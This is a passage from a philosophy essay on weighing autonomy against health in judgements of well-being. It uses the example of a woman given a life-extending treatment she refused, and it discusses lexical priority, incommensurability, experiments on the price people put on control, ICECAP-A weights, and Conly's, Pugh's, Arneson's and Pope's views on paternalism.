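Qizilbash answers arguments from small steps by arguing that the important categories are vague. Because "serious" has no sharp boundary, a serious illness may be worse than any amount of non-serious illness even though no illness is worse in this way than a slightly milder one. "Running one's own life" is vague too, so someone who sets a floor at 0.80 can admit that the real line is blurred and that 0.80 is a convenient place to draw it. This is a good defence of the general idea of a floor, but a hospital committee would still have to decide what to do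 with a patient at 0.79.

### Lexical priority

Griffin says that one value trumps another if the smallest amount of it is worth more than the largest amount of the other. Knutsson calls this strong lexicality and distinguishes it from weak lexicality, which corresponds to discontinuity. He writes such rankings as lists of numbers to compare in order. With autonomy first and health second, the woman's life is (1.00, 80) without the treatment and (0.95, 90) with it. Since 1.00 is greater than 0.95, the treatment makes her worse off, and it would even if the 90 were 9,000. Health matters only between options that leave her equally autonomous, so (0.95, 95) is better than (0.95, 90).

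Lexical priority differs from a very large weight because it allows no number of healthy years to offset even a tiny loss of autonomy. With w at a million, 50,000 healthy years would offset a loss of 0.05, and just ten would offset a loss of 0.00001.

The position has precedents. According to Knutsson, W. D. Ross held that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. It also suits people who think that anyone who asks how many extra years would justify overriding the woman has misunderstood what is wrong with overriding her. But the Century of Ecstasy doesn't support it, because an example in which someone loses nearly everything can't show that the slightest loss matters more than any gain. Defending the position requires an argument specifically about autonomy.

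Two goods can still be compared under trumping or discontinuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that both are compatible with measuring the goods precisely. Someone who gives autonomy lexical priority can compare the woman's two lives and judge the shorter one better.

### When neither life is better

There may also be no answer to which life is better. Joseph Raz imagines someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

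Ruth Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument, and it applies to the woman. Suppose that, after thinking hard, we can't say whether 90 healthy years at 0.95 are better or worse for her than 80 at 1.00. Now add a week to the 90 years. If the two lives had been exactly equal, the extra week would make the longer one better. If we still can't say the longer life is better, the two were not equal.

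In that case, the loss of autonomy has no fixed value in years of life, because no particular number of years exactly balances it. Autonomy doesn't have priority either, because the life with more of it isn't better.

Philosophers disagree about how the options compare in such cases. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. Broome thinks "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate how the options compare. Chang thinks they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, while Griffin and Parfit describe them as roughly equal. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry reserves the word "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation of any kind. Griffin denied that the goods that make a person's life go well are ever incomparable in this sense.

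Pugh's position is close to the idea of rough comparison. He holds that truths about how much different goods count in someone's interests are often very imprecise, so rational people can weigh health and pleasure differently. The sum rule can represent this with a range of weights instead of a single one. If every w from 50 to 300 is reasonable, it would take between 2.5 and 15 added years to make up for the woman's loss. A treatment that added two years would be bad for her on any reasonable weight, and one that added twenty would be good for her. One that added ten would be good for her on some reasonable weights and bad on others, and adding a further week would not change that.

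David Wiggins described a milder kind of incommensurability, which appears in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. He held that two values may have no rate of exchange that holds in every situation, but that one option can still be better in a particular situation. A ten-year gain might outweigh a loss of control for one patient and not for another, and no formula with a fixed w would predict which.

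If the woman's two lives can't be ranked, she can still choose rationally. Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is rational as long as no alternative is better, and by that test she could accept or refuse the treatment. Imposing it for her own good is harder to justify, because it wouldn't leave her better off, though her friends couldn't truthfully say that it left her worse off either.

### Mistakes in using the formulas

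A formula can easily count autonomy twice. Someone persuaded by Pugh might want autonomy both to amplify health and to have value of its own, as in W = H × A + 100A. Under this formula, the treatment raises the woman's well-being only from 180 to 180.5. Using both terms is legitimate if they represent separate contributions. But suppose the weight of 100 came from asking people how many healthy years they would give up to keep control of their lives. Their answers probably already reflect how much less those years would mean to them under somebody else's control. Adding 100A to H × A would then count part of the woman's loss twice. Double counting also occurs if H comes from a health survey that gives people lower scores for depending on others.

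Another mistake is to combine H, which counts all the healthy years in a life, with a value of A that measures autonomy only at a given time. Unless A is averaged over the whole life, a 0.05 fall in A lowers the score under the sum rule by five units, whether the fall lasts a week or half a century.

The choice can even reverse the verdict. Suppose the woman has the treatment at 40 and her autonomy is 0.95 for the remaining 50 years. If we multiply each healthy year by her autonomy in that year and add the results, she gets 40 + 47.5 = 87.5 with the treatment and 80 without it. The treatment is bad for her if the level of autonomy has lexical priority, but good for her if the lifetime total does. Both views are possible, and anyone who uses the word "priority" should say which one she holds.

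The size of w also depends on the units, so w = 100 does not mean that autonomy matters a hundred times as much as health. If we counted health in months instead of years, w would be 1,200. If we kept years but measured autonomy from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, w would be 1. Neither change affects what the woman should want.

Changing the constants in the discontinuity formula, by contrast, changes the results a great deal. If health can contribute up to 400 units instead of 40, the treatment raises her well-being from 300 to about 307, and a healthy life of 240 years would fully make up for losing all her autonomy. Nobody has measured either constant, yet the woman is right to refuse ten extra years in exchange for a slight loss of autonomy if the constant is 40, and would do well to give up all her autonomy for a little more than 160 extra years if it is 400.

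## Measuring the autonomy lost and the price people put on it

Applying any of these rules to a real case requires knowing how much autonomy a person has lost and how much of another good would make up for it. Philosophers have worked more on the first question, and economists more on the second.

### What makes one loss larger than another

If losses of autonomy add up over time, an average fall from 1.00 to 0.95 across 90 years equals having no control at all for four and a half years. That is a large loss for one treatment to cause, and whether it could depends on what the treatment stops the person from doing.

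Steven Wall's view of autonomy in *Autonomy and Options* is close to the one in the running case. He treats it as one objective good among several, which people realise over a whole life or a long stretch of it, and asks what range of options serves it best. He gives no formula, but we can see from his argument why some interferences reduce autonomy more than others.

One reason is that some decisions are more central than others. Liberals often list choices that are central for everybody, such as those about work, intimate relationships, politics and public speech. Wall thinks these lists omit options that are central only for some people. He calls an option "vital" if a person must have it to live the life she has chosen. He imagines a man who has organised his life around family farming until the market drives family farms out of business. The man can still choose among many occupations,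 so he has lost little by the standard list, but he has lost a vital option. The longer someone has been committed to a project, the harder it is to replace. So the treatment closed a vital option for the woman only if she had planned her life around its natural length.

Wall rejects the idea that a larger and more varied set of options is always better for autonomy, so counting options is not enough to measure what is lost. Some options tempt people away from their own plans, as the Sirens tempted sailors. Others, such as marriage, are worth having even though they rule things out later. The quality of options also matters, and it depends on how well they suit the person's own outlook and how good they really are. Raz gives the example of a man trapped in a pit with enough food and water, who can decide when to eat and sleep but has nothing worth choosing. Closing one of a person's two worthwhile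 options therefore damages their autonomy far more than closing one of fifty.

The woman's treatment closes one option, ageing at the natural rate, and opens ten healthy years in which she could work, travel or learn the cello. By a simple count she ends up with more options than she would have had without it, so anyone who claims that her autonomy fell has to point to something other than the number of options. She may still have lost autonomy, because on Wall's view even excellent options do nothing for a person's autonomy if none of them engages her.

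Wall also notes that there could be a level above which more autonomy adds nothing to a person's well-being. If that level were 0.95 or lower, the autonomy the woman loses through treatment would not reduce her well-being. Under both the sum and product rules, though, each additional hundredth of autonomy adds to well-being, up to 1.00.

Duration matters too. Because Wall thinks concern for a person's well-being should focus on her life as a whole, he would generally accept a narrower range of options at one stage if it made her whole life more autonomous. Suppose a clinic makes every decision for an alcoholic for six weeks. Averaged over fifty years, that is a loss of about 0.002, and he may gain decades in which he can keep to his own plans. But the relevant duration is how long an option stays closed, which can be much longer than the interference itself. A surgeon can sterilise a patient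 in an afternoon, and if the procedure can't be reversed, she will never be able to have children.

### Whether a person or nature closes the option

Wall thinks many people exaggerate how much more autonomy is damaged by another person's interference than by an equally large obstacle that nobody put there. In an example he takes from Philip Pettit, a stranger tells you that your car is likely to get damaged if you park it in a certain spot. You take this as a threat, then learn that he was warning you about construction work overhead. Wall asks whether you now have a better range of places to park than you thought, since parking there is a bad idea either way. The warning might even restrict you more than a threat would, because people have some reason to defy an unjustified threat but no such reason to risk being hit by falling masonry.

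Wall accepts that unjustified interference does some extra harm, which he calls "the differential". It makes a person's remaining options worse, because she now pursues them among people who have treated her unjustly. The size of this harm depends on how much the relationship matters to her. It is very small when a stranger interferes once, and large when an employer or a spouse does. When the government of a large modern country interferes, he thinks it is "vanishingly small." People may also have an interest in being respected, which the insult of being overridden may set back, but Wall treats this as a separate loss from having worse options.

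Suppose nobody treats the woman, but a harmless virus has the same effect on her as the treatment. On Wall's account, the virus reduces her options exactly as much as the treatment would, and any further loss comes from the differential. If her doctor of twenty years had put the drug in her tea, that further loss could be large, because she would have to wonder about everything else he had given her. If the health ministry had put it in the water supply, her options would be barely worse than if she had caught the virus.

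Many readers will find the claim about the ministry hard to believe. They may be thinking of disrespect, which Wall counts separately. Their doubt may also arise because options are only one condition for autonomy, as Wall himself says. If autonomy is good because it makes a person the author of her own life, the ministry has taken over part of that role, which a virus can't do because it makes no plans. In reply to a related worry, Wall argues that acting on one's own will is more basic to autonomy than avoiding subjection to someone else's, and that circumstances can also prevent people from acting on their own will. That is a good reason to think natural obstacles reduce autonomy, but it doesn't show that they reduce it as much as human ones do.

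Counting natural obstacles as losses of autonomy also strengthens the case for paternalism. Illness limits a person's options, so if the woman would have been ill from 80 onwards, the treatment prevents one loss of autonomy while causing another. Her autonomy over her whole life might even increase.

The differential also makes it harder to weigh the loss before deciding whether to interfere, because only unjustified interference produces it. Whether the interference is justified may depend on how much autonomy the person loses, and that loss depends in turn on whether the interference is justified. This circularity matters little if Wall is right that the differential is usually small. If it is large, the decision-maker should estimate the loss twice, once assuming the interference is justified and once assuming it isn't, and see whether the verdict changes.

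### Paying to bet on oneself

Economists have tried to measure what people will give up to keep control. Someone who refuses to delegate may simply think she will do better herself, so experimenters have to separate how much she values control from how confident she is in her own skill.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to measure the price people put on control. Their 2012 working paper, an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure and reports on 108 participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware, 86 of whom took part in the main conditions. Each of these 86 saw ten logic and reasoning questions that she would answer later and ten that an anonymous partner would answer. She looked at each question for fifteen seconds, then estimated the chance of a correct answer. She then made ten choices between two bets. One paid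 $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly. The experimenters reminded her of her estimates but did not show her the questions again. If she had given herself a 50% chance and her partner 60%, and still bet on herself, she gave up $2 in expected winnings by her own estimates.

According to the published results, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had cared only about money, given their stated beliefs. They actually did so in 64.9%. On average, they would sacrifice between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

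Premiums varied a good deal between participants, and in the working paper the most common premium was zero. Owens and his colleagues could estimate a consistent premium for 69 people. Using their more cautious method, they found that 18 of them paid to depend on themselves, six paid to depend on their partner, and 45 did neither. Participants often bet on themselves when their own chances and their partner's were close, but when the chances differed by more than 20 percentage points they almost always took the better bet. Most of them therefore behaved as though they would pay only a fairly low price for control.

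People might also bet on themselves because they know less about a stranger's abilities and dislike the uncertainty. To test this, the experimenters gave one group of 26 people their partner's own estimate, the partner's score on a practice quiz and earlier participants' success rate on each question. A dislike of uncertainty should have made the average individual premium smaller in this group, but it was about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 among people with no such information. Yet when the experimenters pooled all the choices, the group with the most information bet on themselves hardly more often than their beliefs implied. Owens and his colleagues attribute this to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners at a cost. With so few participants, it is hard to be confident about whether a dislike of uncertainty plays a part.

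The stated beliefs may be unreliable. The experimenters rewarded honest estimates by comparing each one with a random number. If the estimate was higher, the participant's pay depended on her quiz answer. Otherwise, it depended on a lottery with the random number as her chance of winning. Someone who likes to depend on herself has a reason to overstate her chances, because a higher estimate makes her pay more likely to depend on her own answer. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that under this kind of method, people reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs because they wanted control. At least 68% of what looked like overconfidence was deliberate overstatement. If the same thing happened in Delaware, some of what Owens and his colleagues attributed to overconfidence was a wish for control, and their estimate of the premium is too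 low, a possibility they acknowledge.

It is less clear that these people wanted control. A participant who bet on herself had nothing left to decide. She only had to answer a question, which she had to do whichever bet she chose. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* discusses an older explanation by the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky, that people like to bet where they feel competent. Someone can enjoy betting on her own knowledge without caring much about running her own life.

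### Paying to choose

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) used a task at which nobody could become competent. They recruited 54 people through a University College London website and analysed the results of the 50 who finished. Each participant first made 120 choices between pairs of coloured shapes, trying to discover what rules, if any, made some shapes better. There were no rules, and everybody chose correctly half the time.

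In the next part, participants could choose between two new shapes themselves or let a computer algorithm choose. They knew the algorithm's success rate and fee, which both changed from trial to trial. A correct choice earned £10 in one block of trials and avoided a £10 loss in the other. Delegating had the higher expected payoff in half the trials, but participants delegated in only about 29% of them overall. They kept the choice in nearly half the trials where delegating was the better option, but delegated in only about 5% of the trials where choosing themselves was better.

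Overconfidence explains a little of this, since participants thought they were right about 57% of the time. After accounting for each person's belief, the researchers estimated that participants would forgo £2.50 per trial to keep the choice when they stood to gain money and £3.53 when they stood to lose it. Participants gave up less in practice, about £0.70 per trial, because many of the algorithms on offer weren't worth using. They also judged quite accurately how well they had delegated, which suggests that they knew what they were paying.

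A premium of £2.50 is more than 40% of what these participants expected to earn by choosing for themselves. In the quiz experiment, the premium was at most 15%. So even in laboratory games for small sums, the price people put on control varies too much for us to apply a single figure to other situations.

The choice between shapes is also a very limited kind of autonomy. It expresses no values and advances no plan, and neither option is worth much by Wall's standard of quality. People may like choosing for its own sake, or they may still have suspected there was a rule to find, although that belief should have shown up in their estimates of their own accuracy. Either way, they would not be paying for what the woman lost if the treatment wrecked her plans.

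Experiments with other designs had similar results. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), which found that people value the right to decide for its own sake. They also describe an "authority game" by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, in which players could hand a decision to an agent. Players tended to keep the decision even when this cost them money, and often when it cost the agent money too. The main explanation was that people dislike being overruled. That dislike is closer to the woman's complaint than a preference for picking shapes is.

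*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that a wish to be the author of one's results could explain many of these findings. It cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who refuse to use an algorithm that predicts far better than they do, but become willing to use it if they can slightly influence its prediction. If so little control is enough, then the value people place on control isn't proportional to how much they have, and a constant weight w misrepresents it. The first few hundredths on the scale might matter far more than the last few.

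Some people would rather not choose. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* observes that societies depend on people giving up some freedom of choice in return for security, and that there is as much evidence that people find choice undesirable as that they value it. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026) allows for a preference either for or against delegating in its model, because delegating means losing control but also avoiding responsibility for the outcome. Medical decisions carry heavy responsibility, so a patient might pay to avoid making one even if she would pay to keep control of a quiz bet.

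### Weights from a health survey

Health economists have put a number on autonomy more directly. They often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which count each year of life according to how healthy it is. Because this leaves out much of what people care about, some of them use broader measures. One is the ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that asks adults about five things they may be able to have or do:

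- stability, or feeling settled and secure
- attachment, or having love, friendship and support
- autonomy, or being independent
- achievement, or achieving and progressing
- enjoyment, or having enjoyment and pleasure

Each has four levels, from no capability to full capability. To find out how much people value each level, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, surveyed a random sample of British adults, 413 of whom completed the task. Interviewers showed each person a series of imaginary lives, such as one with high autonomy and achievement but little attachment and enjoyment. The respondent picked the best and worst things about each life, a method economists call best–worst scaling. If people pick full attachment as the best feature more often than full autonomy, they value it more, and the frequencies can be used to score each level.

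Attachment and stability each made up about 22% of the total, and autonomy, achievement and enjoyment about 18% each. The scale runs from 0 for someone at the lowest level on all five to 1 for someone at the highest level on all five.

These scores can be used to compare losses of autonomy with gains in enjoyment. Falling from the second-highest level of autonomy to the second-lowest lowers a person's score by 0.0724, while rising from the lowest level of enjoyment to the next raises it by 0.0719. Someone who experiences both changes ends up only 0.0005 worse off, so a small gain in enjoyment almost fully offsets a large loss of independence.

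Flynn and colleagues found that, for all five capabilities, the difference between the lowest levels counted for more than the difference between the highest. This supports the earlier objection to a constant w. However, the survey can't test Pugh's idea that autonomy amplifies other goods, because the researchers designed it on the assumption that the value of one capability doesn't depend on the level of another.

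The 18% cannot settle the woman's case, because 0 on this scale means having no capability, not being dead. If 0 did mean being dead and each year at full capability counted as 1, losing 5% of her autonomy would take 0.009 from each year, or about 0.8 of a year over 90 years, and ten extra years would easily make up for it. But Flynn and colleagues point out that although the dead have no capability, someone with no capability need not be dead. Without knowing how the bottom of the scale compares with death, nobody can convert its scores into years of life. The researchers describe two ways of making this connection in other surveys: asking people how many years they would trade for a better state or, preferably, including length of life among the features they compare.

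"Autonomy" also has a different meaning here. *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?* explains that this part of the ICECAP-A reflects people's desire to be their own person and "not a liability to others". A paralysed man who directs his carers in everything might report little independence, although he runs his own life. The woman, still fit at 88 because somebody overrode her refusal, could truthfully report complete independence, so the treatment might raise her autonomy score on this questionnaire.

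The weights also come only from Britain. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* (2025) applied them to parents in China because there was no Chinese set. This assumes that Chinese parents value independence, relative to friendship or security, as much as those 413 British adults did.

### How much a price reveals about a value

There is no obvious way to scale laboratory prices up to a whole life. If control were worth 8% to 15% of whatever is at stake, a woman who could expect 90 healthy years would give up between 7 and 13.5 of them to keep it, and the treatment's ten years would fall near the middle of that range. If control were worth about a dollar, as it was in the quiz, she should accept the treatment even if it added only an afternoon. The experiments give no reason to prefer either calculation. They also don't refute people who give autonomy priority,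 since someone could sell control of a quiz bet for a dollar and still refuse to sell control of her medical care at any price.

The participants also chose whether to delegate. As Varelius argued, people who freely hand over a decision may still be governing themselves. These experiments therefore measure how much people dislike giving a decision away, which may be quite different from how much they would dislike having it taken from them after they had said no.

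How much these measurements matter depends on the theory of well-being. On a desire theory, the strength of a person's desire for control determines how much control is worth to her, so a careful measurement of what she would pay comes close to measuring its value, at least if her desire is about her own life and not a game. On an objective list theory, autonomy is good for her whether or not she would pay for it. Someone who would give up all her freedom for a new car undervalues autonomy, and someone who would rather die at 40 than let a doctor choose her blood-pressure tablets perhaps overvalues it. What people would pay is still evidence of autonomy's value, because most of them have some experience of running their own lives, but many of them could be making the same mistake.

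The quality of that evidence depends on why people pay. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, things we choose for ourselves usually suit us better, so choosing may have come to feel rewarding even when it brings no benefit. Second, enjoying what we obtain by our own actions helps us learn how to obtain it again. Third, delegating may feel more uncertain. All three explain why people would pay for control even if it had no final value, and the first closely resembles the hedonist's reply about the despot. They don't prove the hedonist right, but while explanations like these remain plausible, an objective list theorist can't infer the weight of autonomy from what people pay and has to argue for that weight in some other way.

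## Judging the case for a modest weight

One argument for giving autonomy a modest weight is that people use it badly. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people reason poorly in predictable ways, so their choices often defeat their own goals. She calls autonomy "not all that valuable", or at least not valuable enough to outweigh the harm these mistakes do. She concludes that governments should sometimes force people to do what is good for them. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory savings and limit how much people can borrow.

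### From bad reasoning to coercion

Conly starts with a case in which almost everybody would interfere. The man next to her is about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She tells him what it is, but he doesn't believe her. She would pull his arm away, and she thinks that respecting his decision and letting him drink would be cruel. She argues that many ordinary choices resemble his, because they are very bad for the person making them and result only from an error in thinking.

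A soft paternalist can agree about the anti-freeze, since the man doesn't know what he is drinking, but most smokers know that smoking is dangerous. Conly replies that people can know a fact without fully appreciating it. A smoker may recite the risk of cancer and never vividly imagine having it. If education were enough, she argues, nobody would take up smoking. Higher prices and cheaper insurance for non-smokers help somewhat, but about 20% of American adults still smoked when she was writing, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't.

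She also rejects the "nudges" that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler recommend, such as making the best option the default while keeping the others available. She thinks nudges manipulate people instead of reasoning with them, and still leave them free to smoke.

Other writers have tried to limit paternalism to involuntary choices, incompetent people, or severe and immediate harms. Conly thinks these limits fail because they treat differences of degree as sharp divisions. Most people accept seat-belt laws because a crash does its damage at once, but cancer that develops decades later can be just as bad. Similarly, a tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable has much the same effect as a ban. She therefore thinks the only way to judge whether an interference is acceptable is to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, including people's resentment of it.

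Denbow (2014), in her review *Against autonomy*, reports four conditions that Conly applies to limits on portion sizes:

- The law promotes a long-term goal of the people it affects.
- It is likely to work.
- Its benefits are worth its costs.
- It is the most efficient way to get those benefits.

Conly argues that a cigarette ban also meets these conditions, because smokers want long and healthy lives, a ban would keep many people from starting, and milder measures haven't done enough. She presents this as paternalism about means only, in which the government helps people reach goals they already have rather than choosing goals for them.

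Conly says that people value liberty because they believe they are rational agents, well suited to deciding how their own lives should go. If that were the only reason to value it, evidence of widespread irrationality would leave autonomy with little value. But someone who thinks the self-directed life is better than an equally happy life run by a secret despot has another reason to value liberty. Evidence that smokers misjudge risks doesn't affect that comparison. It reduces autonomy's value as a means to health and happiness, but not its final value.

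Conly could reply that a choice made in error has less final value, because it doesn't serve the person's own plans. That is plausible, but it makes the loss of autonomy smaller without changing its weight. Under the sum rule, a cigarette ban could subtract little because w is low or because A hardly falls. Overriding the woman who refused the treatment would subtract little only if w were low, since she understood what she was refusing and made no error. Conly's conditions wouldn't support treating her unless a longer healthy life was among her goals and she had misjudged how to achieve it.

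Denbow's criticisms also suggest that some of Conly's laws reduce autonomy only slightly. She objects that Conly blames people's irrationality for problems that companies help to create. Fast-food restaurants already decide how many chips are in a portion, so a legal limit on portion size mainly restricts the restaurants. A customer who wants more can order twice. Even someone who gave autonomy enormous weight could support that law.

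Paternalistic laws might do more harm over time if they made people worse at choosing. Mill feared that they would weaken individuality. Conly answers that people tend to conform even when nobody forces them to, and that governments can counteract this, for example by making children learn critical skills at school. She adds, following Aristotle, that people become better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance. That argument is stronger for schooling, where children practise reasoning by having to argue both sides of a question, than for bans. Somebody who can't buy cigarettes gets no practice in turning them down.

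### Imposing a weighting

Pugh (2013), in *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism*, doubts that Conly can avoid choosing people's goals for them. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others, regardless of what people think of them, and that the state may promote the better ones. Conly says her paternalism differs because it doesn't impose alien values on people. Pugh replies that it may still impose an alien weighting of the values they already have, which would make it perfectionist in spirit.

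Suppose a retired man values his health but also values smoking with his brother every evening. He knows the habit will probably shorten his life by five years and thinks the evenings are worth it. A cigarette ban doesn't impose a new value on him, because it protects the health he already values, but it puts his health ahead of those evenings when he ranks the evenings higher.

Pugh concedes that coercion might be warranted when people endanger their health only because of a cognitive error. But he worries that a paternalist could define error so broadly that anyone who knowingly accepted a health risk would be accused of one. To avoid this, a defender of the ban has to say what would count as a clear-headed decision to smoke. It's hard to see what would count if the retired man's decision doesn't.

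Conly can point to the many smokers who regret having started. Their regret is good evidence that many of them made a mistake by their own standards, but the ban also applies to the retired man. She could treat his loss as a drawback of the law and argue that the benefits to other smokers outweigh it. The size of his loss then depends on whose weights the government uses. If it uses his, the ban makes him worse off, and the government must justify the ban by the good it does for other people. If it uses standard weights that put health first, the ban may seem to benefit him, but only because officials have replaced his ranking with theirs.

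Autonomy is one of the values that people weigh differently. Suppose the woman, after careful thought, sets w at 300, while her doctors use 100. By her weights, the treatment gives her ten healthy years but takes away autonomy worth fifteen. By theirs, the lost autonomy is worth only five. She and her doctors agree about what is good for her but disagree about how much each good counts.

An objective list theorist can say that there is a correct weight and that the woman has it wrong, but Conly can't say this while claiming only to help people reach their own goals. Even the list theorist needs a reason to think that 300 is a mistake and 100 isn't.

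### Laws and individual doctors

In her précis of the book, Conly says that people would stop her if she tried to do something that would ruin another person's life, and she thinks it makes no sense to let her ruin her own. Wertheimer (2014), in *Against autonomy?*, is largely sympathetic but doubts that preventing self-harm is as permissible as preventing harm to others. He thinks it need only be "permissible enough".

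This is a sensible retreat. Stopping an attacker restricts his choices but protects his victim's. When the government stops someone from smoking, it restricts the autonomy and protects the health of the same person, who has already said which she prefers. The benefit to her health therefore has to justify more of the restriction by itself.

Wertheimer also points out that Conly discusses only coercion by the state, although medical ethics is greatly concerned with what individuals do, often without coercion. In her response to critics, Conly (2014) says that she hasn't supported paternalism by private individuals. They act without public input and without experts examining their reasons, so she thinks they are too likely to make mistakes. (She presumably makes an exception for emergencies, since she would pull the anti-freeze away herself.)

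Many writers think instead that paternalism is harder to justify when the state does it. A law has to treat everyone alike, whereas a doctor can find out what a particular patient cares about. This matters a good deal in the woman's case, because whether the treatment would wreck her plans depends on facts about her that no legislature could know. Conly's reason for distrusting individuals concerns error and accountability, not how much autonomy is worth. If a hospital had an open procedure and a very good record, that reason would mostly disappear, but the hospital would still need to know how heavily to count the woman's refusal.

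### Good choosers and bad choosers

Conly treats poor reasoning as something everybody shares, but Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that people differ. Through no fault of their own, some have less ability to choose well, or less inclination to use the ability they have. For simplicity he divides people into good choosers and bad choosers. A bad chooser might gain a great deal from a paternalistic law over a lifetime, while a perfectly prudent person gains almost nothing, except perhaps the time she would have spent considering bad options.

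Soft paternalism would protect bad choosers from some of their mistakes, but not all, because a choice can be voluntary and still be foolish. Arneson expects bad choosers to have worse lives on average. If, as prioritarians hold, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, then bad choosers' gains from paternalism should count for more than good choosers' losses. He suggests that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers", because it protects people who are already doing well at the expense of people who aren't.

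This argument could make paternalism more attractive without lowering the weight of autonomy. Suppose there are as many bad choosers as good ones, and a law takes 0.03 of autonomy from everybody, gives each bad chooser five more healthy years and gives good choosers none. The table shows how the law changes the well-being of one person of each kind under the sum rule, measured in healthy years. The figures are hypothetical.

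| Weight w | Bad chooser | Good chooser | Total | Total if the bad chooser counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +3.5 | −1.5 | +2 | +5.5 |
| 100 | +2 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| 200 | −1 | −6 | −7 | −8 |

At w = 100, the law does more harm than good unless the bad chooser's well-being counts at least double. That extra concern for her justifies the law without changing how much autonomy matters. At w = 50, the law is worth having even if everyone's well-being counts equally.

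At w = 200, the law makes the bad chooser worse off too, and counting her double makes the result worse. Giving priority to the worse off magnifies whatever the law does to them, so it can support the law only if they gain overall. In this example, the bad chooser gains only if w is below about 167. Arneson's argument therefore depends on the assumption that autonomy isn't too weighty, so it can't be used to support that assumption.

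He doesn't seem to think autonomy has only a small weight. He calls it "a key component" of a person's good and says that a life spent following other people's orders would not be a good one. He also argues against an absolute right against paternalism, but someone can reject that right and still give autonomy a very large weight.

The argument also depends on correctly identifying who chooses badly. Denbow points out that people have often refused to trust the judgement of those on the margins of society. In an 1872 court opinion, an American judge defended keeping women out of the legal profession by citing their "timidity and delicacy". Those who would gain most from good paternalism may also be the most exposed to bad paternalism.

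Arneson's argument hardly applies to the woman. The treatment affects her alone, so nobody else's gains could outweigh her loss. She is also not obviously badly off, since she has eighty healthy years ahead of her and full control of her life.

### Pope's seven conditions

Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, offers a more detailed test, arguing that hard paternalism is justified if and only if it meets seven conditions. The table applies them to the woman's treatment.

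| Condition | The imposed treatment |
|---|---|
| There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold | Assumed for the medical effects; doubtful for the rest |
| The aim is to protect the person from significant harm | Probably fails, because the treatment extends an already long healthy life |
| Her autonomy interest in the restricted conduct is low, or high but irrational | Depends on why she refused |
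| No morally preferable, less restrictive alternative is available | Fails if her doctors could wait and ask her again |
| The interference is very likely to work | Assumed |
| The harm prevented outweighs any harm the interference causes | Met under the sum rule if w is below 200 and the lost years count as a harm |
| The interference is no more restrictive than necessary | Met by a single dose, but not by lifelong supervision |

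Pope allows hard paternalism only to prevent harm, not to provide a benefit. A seat-belt law protects people from injury, whereas a law requiring an hour of exercise a day would make them fitter, and he thinks such a law clearly unjustified. He compares a person's life to a flight from A to B. Others may step in to stop the plane from crashing, but not to send it to C because they think C is a better destination.

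Eighty healthy years is a good outcome by ordinary standards, so giving the woman ninety looks like sending the plane to C. Her doctors could reply that they are preventing the illness that would otherwise begin at 80, just as a seat belt prevents an injury. Both descriptions are accurate. Pope admits that the boundary between harm and benefit is vague, but he requires strong evidence that each condition holds, so a borderline case counts against interfering. If the woman would instead fall seriously ill at 50, the treatment would be much easier to describe as preventing harm.

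None of the formulas for combining autonomy with health distinguishes a harm avoided from a benefit received, so ten healthy years add the same amount to H either way. Pope draws this distinction mainly because he thinks a power to provide benefits leaves more room for imposing ideas of the good that people don't share, a worry close to Pugh's. He also considers the objection that a large enough benefit might justify interference. He imagines a poor family forcing their daughter to marry a rich prince, and says this would be wrong even if she ended up better off and agreed that she was.

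The example doesn't settle the matter, because forcing someone to marry takes away one of the most important decisions in her life. A fair test would combine a large benefit with a slight loss of autonomy. Pope quotes Beauchamp and Childress, who say that "providing major benefits" while only trivially disrespecting autonomy has a highly plausible justification. Someone who agrees with them would drop Pope's restriction, and whether to treat the woman would then depend mostly on how much her refusal meant to her.

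The condition about her autonomy interest addresses this. Pope thinks hard paternalism is easiest to justify when it prevents a serious harm with a small intrusion, as seat-belt laws do. He rules it out when the harm is slight. When the harm and the intrusion are both serious, he thinks it is rarely justified, and only if the person's strong interest in the activity is irrational.

He borrows an example from Donald Regan to distinguish small intrusions from large ones. Stopping people from mountaineering would be a large intrusion, despite the danger, because people build their lives around it and it can be part of who they are. Making them wear seat belts is a small one because hardly anybody builds a life around not wearing a seat belt. By this test, the treatment would be a large intrusion if the woman had planned her life around its natural length.

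In that case, the treatment might not even prevent a significant harm. Pope distinguishes a person's critical interests, the projects and relationships she thinks make her life better, from welfare interests such as health and a minimum income, which almost everyone needs. He gives critical interests precedence when the two conflict. His examples include Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith can matter more to them than survival. If living a natural lifespan is one of the woman's critical interests, giving up the ten extra years for that interest doesn't count as a significant harm to her.

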